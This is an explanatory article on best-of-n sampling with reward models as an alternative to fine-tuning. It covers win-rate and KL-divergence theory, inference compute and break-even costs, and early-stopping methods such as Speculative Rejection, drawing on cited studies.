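# Best-of-n sampling with a reward model as an alternative to fine-tuning: its inference cost, why untuned language models rank their own outputs badly, and when it is preferred for safety

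## What is best-of-n sampling, and what does it replace?

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program samples n answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers use the same scores, or the human judgements behind them, to change the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until a single sampled answer is good enough. Both methods need a model that can produce many different answers to one prompt and some measure of which answers people prefer.

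### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats this until it picks an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is called the answer's log-likelihood.

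If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt gives the same answer every time. If it samples instead, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. One different token near the start changes the context for everything after it, so two sampled answers can end up very different. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a very low temperature makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

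Best-of-n depends on this randomness, since greedy decoding would produce the same answer n times. Even with sampling, Xiao and Zhu point out that a large model's candidates often differ in wording but mean much the same thing, and choosing among near-duplicates gains little.

### Untuned and fine-tuned models

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called an untuned model, or base model. It continues text, so when given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective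 from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights of a pretrained model. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains on those texts, still by predicting the next token. InstructGPT went through this stage and then through the reinforcement learning described below. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

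### Reward models and RLHF

Writing an ideal answer is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this reason for using the second kind of training data, human preferences between pairs of answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected many preferences at once by asking each labeller to rank four to nine answers to one prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

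A reward model turns such pairs into a score. Developers usually start from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then train the result on the pairs. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

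$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that people preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. The function σ converts the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$. If $y_w$ scores two points higher than $y_l$, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training on many thousands of pairs therefore raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others.

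The reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score does not change the loss, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention, for instance at the average score of human-written answers. The scores also reflect noise in the human judgements used for training. In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. That is close to the human level of agreement, but the models still disagreed with the labellers on about three pairs in ten.

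Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the generator, the model that produces the answers. The generator answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (most often PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Over many rounds the model could drift towards strange texts that happen to score well, and for this reason developers subtract a penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the reward

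$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the answers that the trained model gives, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The penalty keeps the answers varied, and keeps them similar to those on which the reward model had its training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a shorter path to the same objective, DPO, which trains the generator directly on the preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, but which changes the weights all the same.

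### The best-of-n algorithm

Best-of-n takes the reward model and leaves the generator alone. The unchanged generator is the reference model, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt, independently, from the reference model.
2. Run the reward model on the prompt together with each answer, and record the n scores.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

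Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty and n is 4. The answers and scores below are invented.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A. "Because there is salt in it." | 0.3 |
| B. "Rivers dissolve minerals from rock and carry them to the sea. The water evaporates and the salt stays." | 1.9 |
| C. "Why is the sky blue? Why do onions make us cry?" | −1.6 |
| D. "The salt comes from fish, which release it slowly as they breathe." | 0.9 |

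The program returns B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B's one-point lead over D means that people are predicted to choose B over D about 73% of the time. Answer C is the sort of continuation an untuned model produces, and selection removes it without training the generator. Answer D is false, yet it outscores A, which is true but unhelpful. If B had not been among the four samples, the user would have received D. The procedure can return only what the reference model has produced, and it always returns an answer, even when every sample is poor.

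Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score in the table, or adding a constant to each, would not change which answer it picks. RLHF also uses the size of the scores, so the two methods can need different reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but that in RLHF such a model can do worse than a less accurate one.

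### The two routes side by side

RLHF involves training two models, first the reward model and then the generator. Best-of-n involves training one, the reward model.

RLHF and best-of-n also need their extra compute at different times. RLHF needs it before release. Reinforcement learning on a 6.7-billion-parameter model took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days, after which each answer required only one sample. Best-of-n skips this run, but every query requires generating and scoring n samples for as long as the system is in use.

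Best-of-n is also easier to undo than fine-tuning. Setting n to 1 restores the original behaviour at the next query, and replacing a faulty reward model takes effect just as fast, since the generator never changed. After fine-tuning, a developer who has kept the old weights can return to them, but removing one unwanted effect while keeping the rest requires more training. For example, Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 chat models in several rounds on their own highest-scoring answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines in poems, and in later rounds Meta addressed this by adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data.

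Best-of-n usually still depends on fine-tuning. The ranker is normally a fine-tuned language model, and the human comparisons used to train it are a large part of the expense of RLHF too. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and their training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time. The generator has usually had some tuning as well. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that answers questions using a text-based web browser. An untuned GPT-3 could not produce commands in the browser's format, so the researchers first trained it on human demonstrations. In both projects, best-of-n replaced only the reinforcement learning stage. A developer could in principle apply it to a purely pretrained generator, and could even try to drop the reward model and have that generator rank its own answers, but whether an untuned model can rank them is a separate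 question.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", a name also used for a form of fine-tuning. The term comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a simple distribution and keeping only the draws that pass a test, so that the kept draws follow a more complicated distribution. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, uses it for a training procedure that generates several answers to each of many prompts, scores them, and fine-tunes the model on the best. He uses "best-of-n" for a closely related method that also generates and scores answers, but gives the best one to the user without fine-tuning the model.

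Best-of-n must take the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, because each user needs an answer to their own question. Someone assembling training data can instead take the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the five highest scores overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

Meta's reports use "rejection sampling" to mean a training method. *Llama 2* describes selecting the best of K answers, then using the selected answers to update the model's weights. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers, and the smaller models trained on its answers. The recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is similar, typically with 10 to 30 answers per prompt. By contrast, Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT paper uses "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for a method that "requires no additional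 training". The two meanings have caused some confusion, and Xiao and Zhu's textbook cites WebGPT as an example of fine-tuning on selected answers, which does not match WebGPT's own description. The distinction matters whenever selection is compared with training, because rejection sampling in Meta's sense is itself a kind of training.

### Early history

The idea is older than large language models. Machine translation researchers had long used a model that needed more compute to rerank candidate outputs from one that needed less. Best-of-n with a reward model trained on human preferences appeared in 2020 as a side experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who were training models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly with reinforcement learning. An appendix describes best-of-n as "a simple alternative", with n between 8 and 512. The researchers sent some of the selected summaries back to labellers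 to collect training data for the next reward model. They also took n as high as 2,048 to see how summary quality changed as they selected harder on a given score, though they considered best-of-n an inefficient way to optimise.

A year later, WebGPT made greater use of the method. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Best-of-n did better, and their best system used supervised fine-tuning followed by best-of-64, with no reinforcement learning.

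Since then the method has become routine. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as among the most widely used ways of improving a model's answers at the time of use, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling* documents a ready-made sampler, with n set to 4 by default, in the company's library for fine-tuning language models, though the company has since marked it for removal.

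## How much does best-of-n gain, compared with fine-tuning?

The gain is easiest to calculate when the ranker that selects the answer also judges it. Suppose a program runs best-of-n on a prompt, then draws one more answer from the same reference model as an opponent. All n + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance, 1 in n + 1, of being the highest scorer. The selected answer loses only when the extra answer scores highest. Its win rate is therefore

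$$\text{win rate} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With n = 4, the answer a ranker selects will outscore a new answer from the same model 80% of the time, as judged by that ranker. A ranker that scored answers at random would also reach 80%, so a high win rate by the ranker's own scores is no evidence that people would prefer the selected answers.

The calculation also assumes that no two answers tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit, and that the true win rate is lower when the same answer can come up repeatedly. In their simplest example, a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n is, the opposing answer is the better of the two half the time, and the selected answer can then at best tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

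### Distance from the reference model

The KL divergence measures how much best-of-n changes the answers users receive, on the same scale as the change from RLHF. The calculation replaces each answer's score with its quantile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the highest draw is $n u^{n-1}$. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by this factor. At n = 4, the best answers become four times as probable, a median answer becomes half as probable, and an answer at the 10th percentile becomes 1/250 as probable.

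The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers took it to be exact. In the two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit.

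The bound is tight when the generator is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.001 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer, but short factual answers may not. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as a request for the capital of France, the bound was clearly too high at n = 20. Earlier papers that plotted win rates against the bound therefore made best-of-n look somewhat less efficient than it is.

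### Diminishing returns

Win rates near 100% don't measure how much better the selected answer is. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of n draws is about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, 2.3 for n = 64 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. The 12 extra draws from n = 4 to n = 16 add 0.7 standard deviations, while the 936 extra draws from n = 64 to n = 1,000 add 0.9.

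Fine-tuning has diminishing returns too. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that reward improves at most as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, provided that very high scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Doubling the gain then takes about four times the divergence, with either best-of-n or fine-tuning.

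These gains are still in the ranker's score. If the score and the true quality of an answer follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

$$\text{expected gain in quality} = \rho \times \text{expected gain in score}$$

with both gains in standard deviations. A ranker that orders pairs at chance has ρ = 0, and the user gains nothing for n times the work. Under the same assumption, a ranker that orders 70% of pairs correctly has a ρ of about 0.59. The last column of the table gives the win rate that such a ranker would achieve if a perfect judge of quality compared its choices with single draws.

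| n | Win rate by the ranker's own score | KL divergence (upper bound, nats) | Expected score of the selected answer (standard deviations above the mean) | Win rate by true quality, 70% accurate ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.3 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.2 | 93% |

A better ranker can achieve the same gain with far fewer samples. One that orders 80% of pairs correctly gains as much quality from 16 samples as the 70% ranker gains from about 80. The bottom row is optimistic because the calculation assumes ρ stays the same among the highest-scoring samples. With real reward models, true quality can fall when n is large.

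### The most that training could achieve

If RLHF training worked perfectly, the generator would end up with the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The RLHF solution and best-of-n both reweight the reference model's answers in favour of high scorers. RLHF uses the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's score, and best-of-n uses $n u^{n-1}$, where u is the score's quantile under the reference model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the factor $e^{cu}$ gives the highest possible win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence, which determines the constant c. This is the RLHF solution with each score replaced by its quantile.

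At every n, the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same distance from the reference model. The gap is largest at n = 2. At n = 4, the optimum is about 80.4%, and best-of-n reaches 80%. No form of training can therefore achieve a noticeably higher win rate, judged by the same ranker, without moving further from the reference model.

The two methods coincide exactly if RLHF uses log u as its reward and sets β to 1/(n − 1), so drawing more samples is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. When the reward is the ordinary score, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves approximately like RLHF with a β that shrinks very slowly as n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 log n).

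Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which best-of-n had better win rates than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues tested best-of-n on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Best-of-8 won most comparisons and barely changed the length of the answers. DPO and a related method, IPO, reached win rates similar to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-8 only at settings that nearly doubled the average length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well, so two methods with equal divergence can still differ in ways that readers notice. The reward model that had labelled the training data also judged these tests, so the results show which answers that model ranks higher, not necessarily which ones people would prefer.

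Gui and colleagues' result concerns only win rate, which ignores the margin of victory. If scores are normally distributed and the divergence is 3.17 nats, as it is for best-of-64, perfect RLHF on the raw score would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.3 for best-of-64, but it would win only 96.3% of comparisons, against 98.5%. RLHF can also reach divergences that are impractical for best-of-n. To reach 10 nats, best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples for every query, whereas in RLHF a developer can lower β and train for longer.

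Researchers disagree about whether the margin should count. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measured average true reward and found best-of-n suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, which contain no direct information about the size of any "true" reward. They instead measure win rate, and judge a ranker by how often it misorders two typical answers. By that standard, they prove that best-of-n is optimal if the developer chooses n well. Their argument is strong for chat and creative writing, where comparisons are usually the only data available, but weaker where rewards have a real scale, such as money saved or tests passed. By either measure, best-of-n needs a good ranker. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*,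 make this point against earlier claims that best-of-n is nearly optimal, since those claims concern the score used for selection, not the true reward.

In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare supervised fine-tuning on good answers with training a reward model for best-of-n, in a simplified setting where answers are strings of bits. If the model being trained can represent the correct solution, fine-tuning learns faster because it handles longer answers better. If the model can't, which method does better depends on how the model falls short.

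### Order and size of scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it works just as well when they all lie in a tiny range. If three answers score 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, and this order is correct, best-of-n returns the best of the three. Reinforcement learning gets little signal from the same scores, because it adjusts the generator according to how far each answer's score is from the average, and these differences are almost zero.

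A reward model that is ideal for best-of-n can be a poor choice for RLHF if its reward variance is low, meaning that it gives similar scores to the answers the generator is likely to produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time RLHF needs for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. This time therefore grows without limit as the variance approaches zero, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

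The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They made a perfectly accurate ranker by compressing that model's scores without changing their order, which reduced the variance of the scores to 0.11. They also trained ordinary reward models, one of which had a variance of 0.63 but correctly ordered only 66% of pairs of the generator's own answers. Over the training runs, the perfect ranker improved the generator much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training directly on the stand-in. This advantage may not last, because in longer training true quality stops rising sooner with an inaccurate model than with an accurate one, and can fall.

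*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in a larger test of reward models. It scored 113 of them on a benchmark of ranking accuracy, then used each one to choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Benchmark accuracy correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87. When 17 reward models were used for PPO training, the benchmark identified the worst ones, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Some top scorers did badly because they had started from a different base model than the generator. A developer can therefore rely on a published accuracy ranking much more when choosing a ranker for best-of-n than when choosing a reward model for RLHF.

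### Measured comparisons with fine-tuned models

In the WebGPT experiments of 2021, best-of-n beat reinforcement learning against the same reward model. More recent comparisons are less one-sided. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) took a supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared selecting among its outputs with training it further by DPO. The models summarised posts from the TL;DR dataset, and another language model judged each summary against a reference summary. Single outputs from the starting model won 62.9% of the time. Selecting from 64 outputs raised the win rate to 73.5%, close to the DPO model's.

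Their selection method, Best-of-Nash, is a variant of best-of-n. A preference model compares the samples in pairs, and the method picks one at random, with probabilities set so that no other sample would beat the pick more than half the time on average. The test used only 100 prompts, so each percentage could be off by several points. On two other datasets selection gained about 25 points, from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%, but the DPO model had trained on both, so the researchers considered a comparison with it unfair. The TL;DR result suggests that selecting from a few dozen samples can roughly equal DPO when the preference model is good, but it is only a rough guide to ordinary best-of-n.

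The most careful recent comparison, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), compares images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after reinforcement learning. The 398 prompts specified particular objects, numbers, colours and positions, and an image counted as correct if two automatic judges passed it. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, about eight samples from the original model matched one from the trained model.

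Best-of-n did worse with a practical picker. When an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model picked the image, best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points behind a single image from the trained model, and it was still behind at 32 samples. People who checked the images found smaller gaps, of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two separate checks. An automatic judge of the same kind as the reward used in training overstated the trained model's lead, while another that resembled the picker found no gap. A comparison that relies on a single automatic judge can therefore favour either method, which is a reason for caution about the language results above.

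The average also combines very different results for two kinds of prompt. On the four-fifths of prompts that did not specify a position, best-of-16 was about as good as the trained model. On the rest, such as a request for one object to the left of another, a single image from the trained model was correct for 92% of prompts. A person looking through eight images from the original generator found a correct one for only 52% of them.

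### Answers that the generator does not draw

The position prompts illustrate a limit that no ranker can remove: selection cannot return an answer that the generator never drew. If each draw has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of n draws is good is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With p = 0.01 and n = 16, the chance that at least one sample is good is only 15%, so even a perfect ranker would fail on 85% of such prompts. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 samples, or about 30,000 if p = 0.0001. An imperfect ranker does worse because it may overlook a good answer when one is present.

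Fine-tuning can raise p itself. Reinforcement learning also depends on the generator finding good answers during training, but what the model learns from one prompt can carry over to others where good answers were rare. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that the trained image model solved at least once in 128 tries but the original generator did not. Given 1,024 tries, the original solved half of them. The original succeeded where the trained model failed on only 3 prompts. Training had mostly made rare successes common. Sampling was not a realistic substitute for training on the prompts the original still hadn't solved after 1,024 tries.

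How rare good answers are depends heavily on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive versions of a model during reinforcement learning on writing code that draws pictures, scoring each version by the best of many samples. The lead of the later versions over an early one shrank as the number of samples grew, and by extrapolation it would vanish between one million and 100 million samples. For mathematics, the paper cites an earlier finding that the lead vanished at 100 to 1,000 samples. Extrapolating that far is imprecise, but curve fitting alone can't explain a difference of three or more orders of magnitude. Best-of-n can compete with training when the reference model produces a good answer every few dozen samples, but fine-tuning remains necessary when the model almost never produces one, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge of their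 own selection methods.

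## Why is it costly at inference, and how far can the cost be cut?

Best-of-n needs extra computation for every answer because the generator writes n candidates instead of one and the reward model then reads them all. If the two models are the same size, the total approaches 2n times the computation for a single answer. Developers can reduce this by stopping weak samples early or by drawing fewer samples on easy prompts. They can also train a model to imitate the selection, which removes the extra computation per query but requires changing the weights, which best-of-n avoids.

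### Counting the operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. (The attention mechanism adds some more, but not much when texts are short.) Let the generator have G parameters and the reward model R, and let the prompt be p tokens long and each answer a tokens. Best-of-n then involves three pieces of work:

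1. The generator reads the prompt, which takes 2Gp operations. All n answers start from the same prompt, so the program can do this once and reuse the result.
2. The generator writes n answers, which takes 2Gna operations.
3. The reward model reads the prompt and an answer n times, which takes 2Rn(p + a) operations.

The total is

$$C(n) = 2G(p + na) + 2Rn(p + a)$$

while a single unscored answer costs 2G(p + a). Suppose that both models have 8 billion parameters, the prompt has 200 tokens, each answer has 500, and n is 16.

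| Work | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the prompt | 200 | 0.03 × 10¹⁴ |
| Generator writes 16 answers | 8,000 | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ |
| Reward model reads 16 prompts and answers | 11,200 | 1.79 × 10¹⁴ |
| Best-of-16 in total | 19,400 | 3.10 × 10¹⁴ |
| One unscored answer | 700 | 0.11 × 10¹⁴ |

Best-of-16 takes about 28 times as many operations as generating one answer, and more than half of them go into scoring. The reward model also processes the same prompt 16 times. If the program caches the reward model's computation on the prompt as well, the ratio falls to about 23.

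Sharing the prompt matters much more when the prompt is long. With a 10,000-token document as the prompt and the same 500-token answers, best-of-16 takes about 18 times as much compute as generating one answer if the reward model reprocesses the document for each answer, but only 3.4 times as much if both models process it once.

A smaller reward model also helps. One with a billion parameters would cut the ratio in the original example from 28 to 14. But a less accurate ranker needs more samples, which can outweigh the saving. In the earlier comparison, a 70% accurate ranker needed about 80 samples to match an 80% accurate one with 16. If the small reward model were 70% accurate and the large one 80%, the small one would require 2.4 times as much compute for the same result.

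### Waiting time, throughput and memory

A user waits less than 28 times as long, because the chip can work on the 16 answers in parallel. The generator must write the tokens within each answer in order, but the answers do not depend on one another. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it can then apply them to 16 answers almost as quickly as to one.

Rough figures for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, show how large this effect is. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter fills 16 gigabytes, and the H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights 500 times takes about 2.4 seconds. The arithmetic for all 16 answers would take only 0.13 seconds at the chip's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the arithmetic units are still idle most of the time. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun,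 Haider and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the waiting time as largely unaffected by n, provided there are enough chips to hold all the answers.

Scoring takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations because the reward model receives finished texts. It can process all the tokens of an answer at once, and one fetch of the weights is enough for thousands of tokens. In the example, scoring accounts for 58% of the operations, but at 40% of the H100's peak speed it would take about 0.45 seconds, or about a sixth of the time.

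The user waits somewhat longer than for a single answer, because the program has to let the longest sample finish. The program also can't display text while the generator is writing it, as chat services usually do, because it hasn't chosen an answer yet.

Extra samples take little extra time only when a chip has idle capacity, and a busy service uses that capacity for other people's prompts. A chip that can generate 120 answers at once can serve 120 users with one sample each, or seven users with 16 samples each. For this reason, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, say that best-of-n reduces throughput by a factor of n even when the sampling runs in parallel, and they regard this as the main obstacle to replacing fine-tuning with best-of-n. Conditions are more favourable for best-of-n on a phone or laptop, where a small model answers one person at a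 time.

Memory limits how many answers one chip can generate at once. For each unfinished answer, the program keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token so far, so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with the answer. Sun and colleagues found that an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could complete at most 120 answers at once. Best-of-480 then requires four chips, or one chip running four times as long.

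Sun and colleagues put the practical range of n at 4 to 128, but they cite estimates that matching the best fine-tuning may take 1,000 to 60,000 samples. At n = 1,000, the example would cost about 1,700 times as much as a single answer. That many samples are not always necessary, since a variant of best-of-n with 64 samples roughly equalled DPO in the summarisation test in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*.

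### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning has a large cost at the start and none of these extra costs later. If a training run takes T operations, and one draw from the trained model is as good as the best of n from the original, the two methods have used equal amounts of computation after

$$\text{break-even queries} = \frac{T}{C(n) - 2G(p + a)}$$

The 320 GPU-days in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project would amount to about 10²¹ operations if each chip averaged 36 trillion operations per second. Best-of-16 adds 2.99 × 10¹⁴ operations to each query in the example, so its extra computation would exceed a training run of that size after about 3.3 million queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach that number in less than four days, and an internal tool with a thousand a day would take about nine years.

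| n | Cost relative to one answer | Break-even for a training run of 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 14.5 million queries |
| 16 | 28 | 3.3 million queries |
| 64 | 110 | 820,000 queries |
| 1,000 | 1,715 | 52,000 queries |

The formula leaves out the cost of the reward model and its human comparisons because RLHF needs them too. It also leaves out several other costs. Developers seldom get reinforcement learning right the first time, and ten trial runs of the same size would move the break-even for best-of-16 to 33 million queries. Training also has to be repeated when the developer's aims change, while best-of-n needs only an updated reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts this as a particular advantage of best-of-n. If a developer revised the preferences every month, each new training run would have to recover its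 cost within that month, which would take about 110,000 queries a day.

Counting operations also ignores that an operation takes far more chip time when generating tokens on a lightly loaded chip than when scoring or training. The assumption of equal quality matters most, because on tasks where the original model almost never produces a good answer, no practical value of n matches the trained model.

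A popular service therefore soon uses up the computation it saved by skipping training. Best-of-n is worthwhile when queries are few, when the aims change often, or when a better answer justifies many times the usual computation.

### Stopping weak answers early

Plain best-of-n finishes every answer, including those that start badly. Sun and colleagues' method, Speculative Rejection, abandons the weaker ones along the way. It exploits the fact that memory is nearly empty when generation starts, because the answers are still short:

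1. Start far more answers than the chip could finish, for example 5,000.
2. Generate tokens for all of them until the memory is almost full.
3. Score each partial answer with the reward model.
4. Stop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as half, which frees their memory.
5. Continue with the rest, repeating steps 2 to 4 whenever the memory fills up again.
6. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

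If the fraction in step 4 is zero and the initial number of answers is n, the procedure is ordinary best-of-n. With a larger fraction, it finishes sooner but discards more answers that might have recovered.

A request for help stealing money from a bank account illustrates the potential saving. The researchers generated 1,000 answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each one after 256 tokens and again when complete. One answer that began by refusing scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 when complete, the highest final score. Another that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every answer that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the best answer. This figure is idealised because nobody can know the right cutoff until all the answers are complete.

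The working algorithm uses a fixed fraction instead, and the researchers tested it on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of user instructions. With the untuned Llama-3-8B generating answers and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scoring them, Speculative Rejection on one GPU matched the scores that plain best-of-n reached with 16 to 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,900 to 3,800 complete answers, in a similar time. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama because its answers are shorter and fill the memory less often.

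Some of the advantage may come from the software. Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but ran plain best-of-n with a standard library function, whose efficiency varies between models.

They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the selected answers with those from best-of-120, using another reward model for the selection.

| Generator | Win rate of best-of-3,840 | Win rate of Speculative Rejection |
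|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

With 100 prompts, differences of a few points could be chance. The results still suggest that early stopping does not ruin quality, although it clearly does worse than the largest n on Mistral. Reducing the compute needed for sampling is of limited use for the instruction-tuned model, because generating 32 times as many complete answers raised its win rate only from 50% to 53.4%.

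Partial scores can mislead because reward models learn from complete answers, and an answer may get better or worse after the reward model has scored it. A mathematical solution may go wrong only in its last step, and an essay with a dull opening may have the best argument. Since the final choice uses complete answers, a misleading early score can't by itself make a bad answer win, but it can make the program discard all the good ones.

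Sun and colleagues found a positive correlation between early and final scores on their prompts, but they expect its strength to vary by prompt, so a single rejection fraction will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. They suggest training reward models to predict the final score from a partial answer. This would make early stopping more reliable but would require a different ranker.

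### Drawing more samples for harder prompts

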